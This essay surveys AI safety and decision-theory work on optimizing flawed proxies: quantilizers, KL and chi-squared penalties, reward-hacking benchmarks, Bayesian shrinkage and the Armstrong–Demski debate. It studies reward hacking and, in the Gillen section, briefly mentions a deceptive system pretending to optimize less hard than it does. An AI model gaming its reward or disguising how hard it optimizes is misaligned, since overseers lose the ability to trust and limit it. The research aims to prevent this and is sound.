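In both problems, the adversary makes every action the policy uses equally good. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. They checked it in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case adversary makes moving towards the pill less attractive and moving towards the water more attractive, until the agent has no reason to prefer any of these moves.

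The guarantees of 7.5 and 8.16 are not comparable, because the two adversaries can make different changes. The KL adversary can't lower one action's value without raising another's. However much it raises the others, it can lower an action's value by at most (1/β) × ln(1/D(a)). With β = 1, that is 2.3 points for an action with a base probability of one in ten, and 13.8 points for one in a million. A KL penalty is the right response if the proxy's errors on very rare actions are only moderately larger than its errors on common ones.

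This helps explain Kwa and colleagues' theorem that heavy-tailed errors let a model reach very high scores with almost no KL divergence. If an error has a heavy tail under D, the average of e^(β × c) is infinite for every β above zero. Such errors therefore lie outside the KL adversary's uncertainty set, however strong the penalty. If the tail is light enough for the average to be finite, subtracting a constant from every error brings the errors inside the set. The constant lowers the guarantee but doesn't change the best policy.

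The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a similar formula to describe decision-makers who distrust their own models. In their version, nature draws the state of the world from a distribution that hurts the chooser, but faces a KL penalty for moving away from the chooser's reference model. Suppose a bet pays 1 in one of two states that the reference model treats as equally likely. With a penalty weight of 1, nature lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 27%, at a penalty of 0.11, so the chooser values the bet at 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38. She would rather have a sure 0.4, and the formula doesn't penalize her for taking it every time.

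In RLHF, the penalty applies to the system's own actions and discourages it from taking the same action every time. The adversary implied by this penalty changes the value of actions but not the probabilities of different states. Adding the penalty therefore does not make the model averse to bets with unknown odds. Hansen and Sargent's penalty is much closer to the caution people show with Ellsberg's urn.

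### Proxies with a known correlation

Designers may not know the average overestimate k, but they may have some idea of how well the proxy tracks true value in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, uses this relationship to define reward hacking. A reference policy, such as existing human behaviour, serves as the base distribution. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

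Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the system for how far its *occupancy*, the share of time it spends on each combination of situation and action, differs from the reference policy's. They measure the difference with the *chi-squared divergence*, which in the notation used for the quantilizer is the average over D of (P(a)/D(a) − 1)². In their experiments, penalizing differences in occupancy led to more true reward in every environment than penalizing differences in action probabilities alone. Results were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty with the chi-squared version than with the KL version, and true reward was often higher.

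Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned the definition into a maxmin problem. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. We can derive the resulting guarantee by rescaling both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. True reward then splits into two parts:

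true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × W

W is the part of true reward that has no correlation with the proxy, and the adversary is free to choose it. Let z be the policy's average proxy score on this scale and χ² its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The policy is sure to gain r × z from the first part. To do the most damage with the second, the adversary makes W low wherever the policy has moved towards and high wherever it has moved away. But W must have no correlation with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit the part of the move that simply follows the proxy score. That part accounts for z² of the divergence. The policy therefore improves on the reference policy by at least

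r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

If r is 0.8 in the ten-action example, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action could end up 0.28 standard deviations worse than the reference policy, which would be reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The best policy guarantees an improvement of about 0.61 standard deviations. It takes the action that scores 10 about 29% of the time, and the probability falls by about five percentage points with each step down, to 4% for the action that scores 5 and zero for anything lower. So when the correlation is known, the best policy reduces the probability gradually as the score falls, whereas the quantilizer, which is best when the average error is known, gives equal chances to every action above a cut-off.

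The formula is close to ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues. ORPO doesn't subtract z², and it multiplies the penalty by √(1 − r²), while the maxmin formula effectively uses √(1 − r²)/r. The two multipliers are similar when r is 0.9, but the maxmin multiplier is more than three times as large when r is 0.3.

### Experiments in five environments

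Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO on five standard reward-hacking tasks: traffic control, pandemic management, glucose regulation for a patient, tomato watering in a grid world, and RLHF. The proxies are wrong in different ways. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out political cost. In the RLHF task, a 70-million-parameter model supplies the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter model stands in for the true reward.

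The maxmin policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO in these tasks and were competitive with it on true reward. The improvement in worst-case returns is less surprising, since the new method maximizes them. True reward is a better guide to practical value, and the advantage there is less clear.

In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative than the worst case alone. For each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 reward functions at random from the uncertainty set and scored the finished policies on all of them. The maxmin policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, so its caution didn't lower its average result. But these rewards still came from the set that the method assumes. A second version of the method, which also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, did even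 better at some correlations. It did worse when the true reward depended on features it had not seen in training.

Part of the improvement comes from better network training rather than the maxmin formula. Both methods train a network to estimate the ratio of P to D. The original ORPO trained this network too little, so its policies spent time on situations and actions that the reference policy never encountered, where the guarantee fails. When Liu and colleagues trained the network properly, ORPO's worst-case returns improved too. They excluded runs with such visits from the worst-case averages and reported separately how often the visits occurred. They found none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but suspect the network may have missed some.

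Someone also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and RLHF. They say there is currently no principled way to find the best value. ORPO's procedure picks the value that earns the most true reward, which a designer can't do when true reward is unknown.

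### When quantilizing helps and when it does not

Taylor's theorem requires that the adversary, which can lower true value below the score, gets no extra error budget by raising true value elsewhere. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this restriction. He assumes only that the *net* error over the base distribution is at most k, so the proxy may greatly overrate some actions if it underrates others enough to compensate. He reasons that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but should then demonstrate them properly. The best policy then depends on how large the errors can be in each direction.

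| Limits on the proxy's errors | Policy with the best guarantee | Ten-action example with k = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates by at most c, overrates by any amount | A quantilizer | With c = 1, the top five, which guarantee 6.1 |
| Overrates by at most c, underrates by any amount | Always the top scorer, or imitation of D | With c = 3, the top scorer, which guarantees 7 |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation of D | All ten, which guarantee 5.05 |

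In the first row, every action that the policy neglects might be c points better than its score, which would let the adversary impose larger losses elsewhere. The best q is therefore the solution to Taylor's problem with a budget of k + c. When c = 0, the policy again draws from the top three. As c grows, the policy has to become less selective, and in the ten-action example it should imitate D once c passes 4.05.

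The third row is the most discouraging for quantilizers. Suppose the system draws from the top three actions, and the adversary makes the action that scores 10 a million points worse and the action that scores 1 a million points better. The errors cancel over the base distribution D, so the proxy still looks accurate on average, but the system's expected loss is about 333,000 points. Any policy that differs from D must give some action more probability than D does and another less, so an adversary can exploit every such policy in the same way.

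Which row applies depends partly on the effects of ordinary human actions. If most of these actions are roughly harmless, the net error is a good guide to the size of the overestimates, and quantilizing makes sense. But ordinary actions may have large effects far in the future, some very good and some very bad, that cancel out. A quantilizer could then keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that offset it.

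Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations:

- In a driving task, the car should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right.
- In a task with a hopping robot, the robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In a pinball game, the proxy is the score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

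In all three tasks, a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy did badly on true reward, and the quantilizers beat it. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizing was somewhat worse than imitating.

The results also don't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Only pinball, of the three tasks, has such a limit, yet the quantilizers did best at hopping. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and learned an approximation of the policy that the theorem describes. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents some bad failures, but weaker evidence for quantilizing in particular, since imitation prevents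 the same failures.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

These proofs show only that a given policy is optimal for a given uncertainty set. They do not establish that soft optimization is the rational response to a flawed proxy, because it is easy to find some uncertainty set for which a policy is optimal. For example, if the set contains a single possibility, in which all actions are equally good, every policy is optimal. Brekelmans and colleagues show how to construct a worst-case adversary for almost any policy that randomizes, including policies that are not optimal for the problem at hand.

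We also can't infer the set from the policy. A draw from the top three of ten actions is optimal for any k between 0.3 and 0.6. Similarly, a developer can reward a system for acting unpredictably, or penalize its KL divergence from a uniform choice among actions, and get exactly the same behaviour, but the two descriptions imply different sets of errors that the policy withstands. Earlier work used the first description, and its plots seemed to show that such a policy wasn't robust even to the reward it had trained on.

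The three uncertainty sets differ most on rare actions, which a wide search tends to find. The table shows the most that each adversary could subtract from the value of a single action, with k = 0.45, r = 0.8 and β = 1.

| What the designer assumes about the errors | Penalty | Action with base probability 1 in 10 | Action with base probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of at most k | Largest ratio of P to D | 4.5 points | 450,000 points |
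| Correlation of r with true reward | Chi-squared | Up to 1.8 standard deviations | Up to 600 standard deviations |
| Average of e^(β × error) of at most 1 | KL | 2.3 points | 13.8 points |

A developer who thinks that one output in a million could be catastrophic should not expect a KL penalty of ordinary strength to prevent it. But using a quantilizer loses performance if the developer is sure that no output could be very bad. The choice between the two methods depends on facts about the proxy that the duality proofs assume.

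In principle, designers can measure k by drawing actions from the base distribution and comparing their scores with their true values. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, one of which has the top score but is worth −20, the average overestimate is 0.031. With that figure, designers following Taylor's rule would draw from about the top 77 plans, which gives an expected true value of about 9.2, against about 7 for a draw from the top ten. But designers who checked only 100 plans would usually miss the bad one and estimate k as zero, and following Taylor's rule they would then choose the bad plan.

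A larger sample solves that problem, but not the problem of reviewers who share the proxy's mistakes. In Gans's example with three outputs, the reward model overrates output C by 0.24, and C makes up 2% of what the original model writes, so k is 0.0048. At this k, Taylor's rule is to draw from the top 51% of outputs, which consists of C and A in their original proportions. The expected acceptability is then 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the original model. But reviewers who like the spurious feature that the reward model overrates will measure a k of zero, and for any k below 0.0004 the optimal policy is to return C every time.

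## The Bayesian reply: model the errors and maximize expected value

Every worst-case rule so far depends on someone's estimate of how wrong the proxy can be, expressed as an average overestimate, a correlation or a margin. A Bayesian would turn the same information into probabilities and still maximize expected utility. If her probabilities are right, the option she picks will on average be as good as she forecast. Selection then produces nothing that looks like sabotage, and premise 3 loses its main support.

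### Why the best option need not disappoint

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in the same paper that named the optimizer's curse. As *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains, the chooser starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the options' true values before she sees any scores. She treats the scores as evidence and ranks the options by their *posterior means*, which are their expected true values given the scores. She then has no reason to expect disappointment:

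1. An option's posterior mean is its expected true value given all the scores.
2. The scores determine which option has the highest posterior mean, so learning which one won adds nothing to what the scores had already told her.
3. The winner's expected true value is therefore still its posterior mean.

Raw scores fail this test because they are right on average only among options with the same true value. The chooser sees only the scores, so she needs an estimate that is right on average given those scores.

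If true values are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s_V, and each score adds independent normal error with standard deviation s_X, then

posterior mean = μ + [s_V² / (s_V² + s_X²)] × (score − μ)

This is the *shrinkage* formula. It moves every score towards the prior mean, and further when the errors are larger. If errors are as spread out as true values, it halves each score's distance from the mean. In the earlier search of 1,000 options, it turns the winner's average score of 4.6 into a forecast of 2.3, which matches the winner's average true value.

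When every option has the same prior and the same error variance, all the scores shrink by the same fraction, so their ranking doesn't change. Shrinking then changes the forecast but not the choice, unless the chooser can also pick something outside the list, such as doing nothing.

The formula depends on the normal distributions. *Updating Toward the Signal* shows that, without restrictions on the distributions, a posterior mean need not lie between the prior mean and the score. Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The prior mean is 5, but a score of 6 makes it almost certain that the option is worth 10.

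A higher score can also indicate a lower true value. In an example from the *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an option that scores 0.4 is probably worth about 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is probably worth about −0.4, because its error is probably near 1. A Bayesian who knows this chooses the option with the lower score.

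### Options with unequal reliability

Shrinking can also change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of the score that survives shrinking | 80% | 20% |
| Posterior mean | 2.4 | 1 |
| Score minus two standard deviations of error | 2 | 1 |

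The Bayesian picks A, and so does a pessimist who subtracts two standard deviations from each score. Cautious behaviour is therefore not in itself evidence for a worst-case rule.

If B's score rises, the pessimist switches to B once it passes 6, but the Bayesian switches only once it passes 12. If a system searched a million options as unreliable as B, the best of them would score about 10.9 on average. The Bayesian would shrink that score to 2.2 and still prefer A, while the pessimist would prefer the new option unless the margin were more than five standard deviations wide. So a Bayesian can be more cautious than a pessimist under heavy search, because her discount grows with the score and the pessimist's margin is fixed.

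*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that an option with a smaller but more accurate estimate may be the better choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this concern about charity, where estimates of the value of AI safety research are much less certain than estimates of the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

All of this assumes that the chooser has a prior. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how much the prior matters. In its example, ten boxes hold gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labeled 50, and its estimate is exact. For the other nine, the estimate is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine hold 45 coins, so a chooser who picks the box marked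 60 because it looks best gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

A chooser could work out most of this from the labels. The nine estimates have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so the boxes' contents probably differ very little. Shrinking 60 accordingly towards the average estimate of 48.6 gives about 49, so she takes the exact box, which holds 50. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because the data help to fix the prior. But nine boxes are too few to estimate a variance well, and 49 is very close to 50. If she had firmly believed beforehand that such boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 8, she would have expected about 52 coins in the box marked 60 and picked it.

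*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, arguably more so under selection, and proposes adjusting the shrinkage separately for each experiment.

### Armstrong: put the uncertainty into the goal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, extends the remedy from measurement errors to mistakes about what people value. He argues that if designers properly account for all their uncertainty about values, no Goodhart problem remains.

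For example, suppose designers tell a cleaning robot not to break a vase and forget to mention anything else. A robot that assumes the vase is everything they care about will drive over a violin to save three seconds. Suppose instead that the robot treats the vase as one example of the things people care about. It gives any unlisted object a 10% chance of mattering, and counts breaking an object that matters as being as bad as losing 60 seconds. Driving over the violin then has an expected loss of six seconds, which is more than the three seconds saved, so the robot goes around it.

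Armstrong doesn't think that any distribution over values will do. *When Goodharting is optimal* gives conditions under which designers need not fear Goodhart effects unduly:

- The system maximizes the probability-weighted sum of the candidate reward functions, instead of picking the most probable candidate.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the system doesn't mark it down for being complicated.
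- The candidates are on a common scale, so that one that allows enormous scores can't take over.
- If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the designers build that in.

Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet. The last one can change behaviour drastically. Suppose a robot has 100 turns to divide between two squares, and assigns a 51% probability to people valuing time on the left square and 49% to their valuing time on the right. If value is proportional to time, the robot should spend all 100 turns on the left. Armstrong defends even this, because supporters of either square would accept the rule before learning which square had the higher probability. If value is the square root of the time spent, the best split is about 52 turns to 48. Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart effects comes from tacitly knowing that human values are of this second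 kind, where twice as much friendship would not make up for having no fun.

### Demski: the mixture is another proxy

Abram Demski once believed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but retracted this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The essay starts from the intuition that a weighted average of nearly right proxies is itself only a nearly right proxy, so if such proxies are unsafe to optimize hard, the average is too. The average may withstand more optimization pressure before it fails, but Demski calls this a quantitative difference and sees no reason to expect a qualitative one.

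The difference can be very large. In the earlier normal example, the winner among 10 options had an expected error of 1.1. If designers average four proxies with independent errors, they can search a million options before the winner's expected error reaches that level. Demski's intuition is more accurate when the proxies share errors. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all of them, the winner's expected error in a search of a million options stays above about 2, however many proxies designers average.

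Demski next replies that the three-step proof shows only that a Bayesian expects no disappointment according to her own beliefs. Suppose she is certain that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1. She keeps 80% of each score when she should keep half. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options scores 4.6, and she forecasts a value of 3.7 but gets 2.3. No amount of experience will correct her, because updating can't raise a probability of zero. If she had given even a little weight to a standard deviation of 1, she would have learned the true value. The realizability assumption is that she gives the truth some weight, and Demski doubts that it holds for an agent that is a small part of the world it is trying to model.

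Demski would rather ask for *calibration*, meaning that nobody could improve the forecasts by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. If options forecast at 3.7 keep delivering 2.3, a calibrated learner lowers those forecasts, even if it has no hypothesis that explains the gap. If options forecast above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the learner corrects those forecasts too, and an option at 0.989 may become the top choice. Demski thinks calibration handles much of regressional Goodhart. It gives no assurance about extremal Goodhart, because a learner calibrates from its track record and has hardly any record for scores it has rarely seen.

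Maximizing expected value can select a plan that scores badly on the true utility function, even when that function is among the candidates. Suppose the true function has a weight of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each. One plan scores 8 on all four, while another scores 15 on each of the wrong ones and 0 on the true one. The second plan has a weighted average of 9, so the system chooses it. On a first pass, Demski concludes that a utility function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any influence on the choice, but adds that plausible candidates usually overlap enough to make the problem less severe.

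The last reply concerns adversarial Goodhart, where the best policy is often random, as with quantilizers. Demski accepts that a Bayesian can reason about opponents, so this is a gap in the simple account more than an objection to Bayesianism. The opponent can arise within the system itself, because a search through a rich enough space of hypotheses may find some that are themselves optimizers with their own goals.

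### Armstrong's rejoinders and the second level

In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong agrees that the argument needs realizability and suggests that designers can get it by defining a person's true preferences as whatever a specified procedure extracts from the evidence about that person. If the set of hypotheses is huge, it then contains the right answer by definition. Armstrong adds that the designers needn't foresee every problem, as long as any problem that came up would count as one under the preferences they define.

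He also says the one-half threshold depends on the assumption that the true utility function is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any one thing they value would leave people much worse off, the mixture reflects that. In the two-plan example, if the true utility function assigned the second plan −20 instead of 0, the plan's weighted average would drop from 9 to 1 and the system would choose the first plan.

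Demski is unsure that people have anything as exact as a utility function, so prefers methods that work without realizability. But one alternative Demski mentions is close to the Bayesian approach. The system multiplies the candid utility functions' scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, so a plan that scores 0 on any candidate scores 0 overall. Maximizing that product is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the scores' logarithms, which is a Bayesian mixture of utility functions that fall steeply near zero.

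Another commenter suggests that the system should ask its overseer whenever a plan scores very badly under some plausible hypothesis. This would prevent many mistakes. Demski replies that asking takes time and effort, so at some point the system will stop asking while several hypotheses are still plausible. It will then search hard for plans that score well on the mixture of those hypotheses. Unfamiliar plans greatly outnumber familiar ones, and their scores vary most from one hypothesis to another, so the plan it picks may well be terrible under some of them.

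The *AISC team report* accepts both sides' main claims. An agent with ideal beliefs can do no better than maximize expected utility. Without ideal beliefs, the agent maximizes an estimated posterior mean, which is a proxy for the ideal one, and a hard search selects for errors in that proxy. Modelling those errors would only create another proxy one level up. The *AISC team report* expresses hope that the first round of Bayesian reasoning still narrows the gap between proxy and target, but doubts that further rounds would help, since the first should already include everything the agent knows.

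### Priors and adversaries

In 2017 Demski had already argued, in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, that designers who use a distribution over utility functions still have to specify it correctly and get no new formal guarantee. Assuming an adversary with limited power to deceive does yield guarantees. The commenter's objection that specifying the adversaries is no easier than specifying a prior is partly right. To build a quantilizer, designers need to specify only one number, the average overestimate k, which is easier to state and check than a full prior over the error of every action and how those errors are correlated. But designers who distrust their prior because they may have missed something have the same reason to distrust k.

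*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* also describes a way to combine hypotheses without averaging them. The system makes a prediction only when its leading hypotheses closely agree. One good hypothesis among a hundred is enough to block a harmful prediction, but the other 99 can also block a good prediction by disagreeing with it.

Armstrong replies to worst-case rules in general in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argues that anyone who prefers such a rule should have a reason to expect it to work better, and can include that reason in the Bayesian mixture and weigh it against other considerations. Suppose designers know that exactly one of 100 features of the world is vital, but not which, and that losing it would destroy all value. A plan would sacrifice one of the 100 and double the value of everything else. The mixture gives the plan an expected value of 0.99 ×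 2 = 1.98, against 1 for doing nothing. A worst-case rule gives it 0, because the sacrificed feature might be the vital one. Armstrong thinks taking the minimum discards what the designers know about the odds. This criticism is fair if 1% is a real estimate, but weaker if the figure only means that they have no idea of the odds.

A commenter objects that an enemy may have chosen the unknowns. Suppose a driver must choose one of three roads, and an opponent has one landmine to place. The driver should pick a road at random, which gives her a one-third chance of meeting the mine wherever it is. She finds this policy by looking for the worst probability distribution over the mine's position, which seems to be exactly what a minimum rule does.

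### Least favourable priors

The driver's policy is also a Bayesian one. If she believes that the mine is equally likely to be on any road, picking at random maximizes her expected utility. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a simple version, the conditions are:

- There are finitely many acts and states of the world, and the chooser may randomize over the acts.
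- The uncertainty set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every mixture of its members.
- The adversary has to commit before the chooser's random draw.

Write U(P, c) for the expected utility of policy P under distribution c. Then

max over P of [min over c of U(P, c)] = min over c of [max over P of U(P, c)]

The distribution that solves the right-hand side is the *least favourable prior*, the one that minimizes the highest expected utility any available policy can achieve. Every maxmin policy maximizes expected utility under this prior.

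The equation requires randomization. In a choice between black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn, both sides equal 1/3 if the chooser may toss a coin. Without the coin, the left side drops to 0 and the right side stays at 1/3.

The theorem doesn't fully settle the dispute, even if it makes the maxmin rule a special case of Bayesianism, partly because the prior doesn't single out the maxmin policy. In the earlier example with ten actions, the worst errors left the actions that scored 10, 9 and 8 worth 7.5 each. A Bayesian who believes that is equally happy to draw from the three at random or to take the top scorer every time. The random draw guarantees 7.5 and the top scorer only 5.5, but her beliefs give her no reason to care about the difference.

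The prior can also change with the menu. The chooser has one prior within each choice, unlike Paranoid Perry, who expects a different coin for each bet. But a maxmin chooser would pay a little extra for each of Ellsberg's two popular answers, and no single prior supports both, so she needs a different prior for each choice.

Nobody has to believe the least favourable prior. It is calculated from the payoffs, so doubling one of the prizes would change it, even with no new evidence about the urn. A Bayesian therefore can't accept it as a belief, but someone who can't settle on a prior may still value it as a way to find a policy with a guarantee.

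### Neth on features that the proxy leaves out

Neth mostly sets uncertainty aside, but his results help show how much the Bayesian reply can achieve. In his model, which comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), the world has many features, a proxy counts only some of them, and increasing any feature uses limited resources. Maximizing the proxy then drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because resources spent on uncounted features could have gone to counted ones.

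This isn't always a disaster, so Neth looks for conditions under which it is. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best feasible worlds all keep at least one uncounted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best world. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds when some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and any feasible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

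His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and resources limit the world to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below 0. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a world with no beauty and a true value of about 4.25. From a start at (2, 2), maximizing the same proxy would have raised true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

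To test the Bayesian reply on this example, suppose the designers are unsure whether beauty matters and maximize x + w × y, where w is the weight they give to beauty.

| Weight on beauty (w) | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

The designers can get beauty's weight wrong by a factor of almost four and still improve on the starting point. This supports Armstrong's claim that rough weights usually do little harm. But the result depends on diminishing returns, which come here from the resource limit, and beauty still goes to zero if its weight is below about 0.05. A feature that nobody has thought of has a weight of zero. Armstrong concedes that Goodhart problems will always remain if key variables are missing. Armstrong and Neth both quote the computer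 scientist Stuart Russell's remark about optimizers pushing variables left out of their objective to extremes.

Neth sees a dilemma for decision theory here. A utility function that captures everything people value is too complicated to write down, and a narrower one that can be written down is a proxy. Using several proxies helps, but they can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

One remedy Neth considers is *chill optimization*, which means optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when true value starts to fall, and looking for a better proxy. Suppose the system in the example starts from (3, 3) and first uses the spare resources to raise happiness. True value climbs to about 6.58, then starts to fall when further happiness comes at the expense of beauty. Stopping there achieves almost all of the best possible value, 6.64. The designers need neither a prior nor an uncertainty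 set, but they have to notice the decline in time. Neth points out that the harm may be delayed, have other causes, or involve features that nobody is measuring.

### Gillen's limit on optimization

A quantilizer has a setting for how hard it optimizes, and Demski complained in 2017 that nothing tells designers how far to turn it. Gillen (2023) proposes an answer in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which is to let the measured reliability of the proxy set the limit. The method combines Bayesian and worst-case reasoning:

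1. The system learns a probability distribution over utility functions, for instance from outcomes that people have labelled.
2. The designers test it on ordinary cases that they held back from training. This gives a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on its average error in cases of that kind.
3. The uncertainty set contains every utility function that is consistent with the bound.
4. The system chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over that set.

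Better evidence shrinks the set and allows harder optimization. The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but it also avoids the highest scorers when the estimates of their value are too noisy.

The bounds can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical upper bound of about 16% on the error of a program for reading handwritten digits, when the actual error is about 1.8%. This looseness may do less harm than one would expect. In the example of the ten actions, if the true average overestimate is 0.045 but the designers can only show that it is below 0.45, they will draw from the top three actions, which actually guarantees 8.85. If they had known the true figure, they would have taken the top scorer and guaranteed 9.55.

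Gillen acknowledges other limits. Strong optimization would require very high certainty about values, so developers will be tempted to bypass the cap, and a deceptive system might pretend to optimize less hard than it does. The bound also doesn't account for mistakes that the labellers share with the proxy. It provides almost no information about situations that never occur in the training data. Gillen says designers must then rely entirely on prior information about how similar the new situation is to the old ones.

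## Money pumps and other costs of the maxmin rule

A chooser who distrusts every prior may turn to the maxmin rule, but the rule has drawbacks even when nobody is working against her. Some of them appear only when she learns something between decisions.

### A coin toss she would rather not see

In Soares's coin example, where the chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%, a maxmin chooser refuses to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1.10 on heads, and refuses the same bet on tails, but accepts both bets together.

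Now suppose a second coin, which is fair, decides which one of the two bets the bookie will offer. If she has to answer before the toss, her chance of winning is

1/2 × h + 1/2 × (1 − h) = 1/2

whatever the first coin's chance of heads, h. She expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts. If she sees the toss first, she knows which bet is on offer, its worst case is an average loss of 6 cents, and she refuses. The toss is no evidence about the first coin, yet she would pay almost 5 cents not to see it.

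If an expected-utility maximizer gives probability p to the bookie reweighting the first coin after the toss, she values the offer at 5 − 11p cents both before and after seeing the toss. The maxmin chooser changes her mind because she applies a single value of h to both bets before the toss, and afterwards she uses the worst value for the one bet she has.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose Raiffa's coin toss will decide whether her $100 ticket on Ellsberg's urn pays on black or yellow. With the widest uncertainty set, she values the ticket at $33.33 before the toss, but afterwards she will sell it for a cent.

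### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) argue that almost anyone who cares about ambiguity is vulnerable to one, whatever formula describes their preferences.

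Elga and Gustafsson define ambiguity sensitivity using two propositions, one less ambiguous than the other. For example, the first could be that a fair coin lands heads, and the second that a ball drawn from an urn of green and white balls, in unknown proportions, is green. Someone is *ambiguity-sensitive* if she prefers a bet on heads to a bet on green, and a bet on tails to a bet on white. (Swapping the two propositions gives the ambiguity-seeking case.) They also assume that she can rank any two acts, that her rankings are transitive, and that both remain true after she learns something.

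The main assumption about learning is *Learning Elimination*: once an agent has learned a fact, her preferences between acts depend only on what the acts pay in the states that are still possible. If a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500 and you learn that it was 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and 18. This differs from the sure-thing principle, which restricts preferences before any learning and which defenders of ambiguity aversion already reject.

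The proof turns on one piece of news, whether the coin and the ball *match*, meaning heads with green or tails with white.

1. If they match, bets on heads and green pay the same, and so do bets on tails and white. She is indifferent within each pair.
2. If they don't match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on white does, and a bet on tails exactly when a bet on green does.
3. Suppose that, given a mismatch, she likes green at least as much as heads. Then she prefers heads to green now, but will like green at least as much whichever news she gets.
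4. Suppose instead that, given a mismatch, she prefers heads to green. By step 2, she then also prefers white to tails. So she prefers tails to white now, but will like white at least as much whichever news she gets.

Either way, she can foresee a *preference reversal*. To see how it costs her money, suppose that between 40% and 60% of the balls are green and each ticket pays $100. Suppose also that she follows the maxmin rule, values money in proportion to its amount, and updates every distribution in her set separately. A heads ticket is worth $50 to her and a green ticket $40. News of a match or a mismatch ties the coin to the urn, so the chance of heads now also lies between 40% and 60%, and the heads ticket drops to $40. Now consider these offers:

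- She starts with a heads ticket that carries a $1 charge, worth $49.
- She can pay another $1 to avoid the news and any further offers, which leaves her with $48.
- Otherwise she hears the news and can then swap her ticket for a green one with no charge.

After the news, she would value her own ticket at $39 and the green one at $40, so she would swap. She foresees this, and she now values a green ticket at only $40. She therefore pays the extra dollar, although she could have kept the $49 ticket by refusing every offer.

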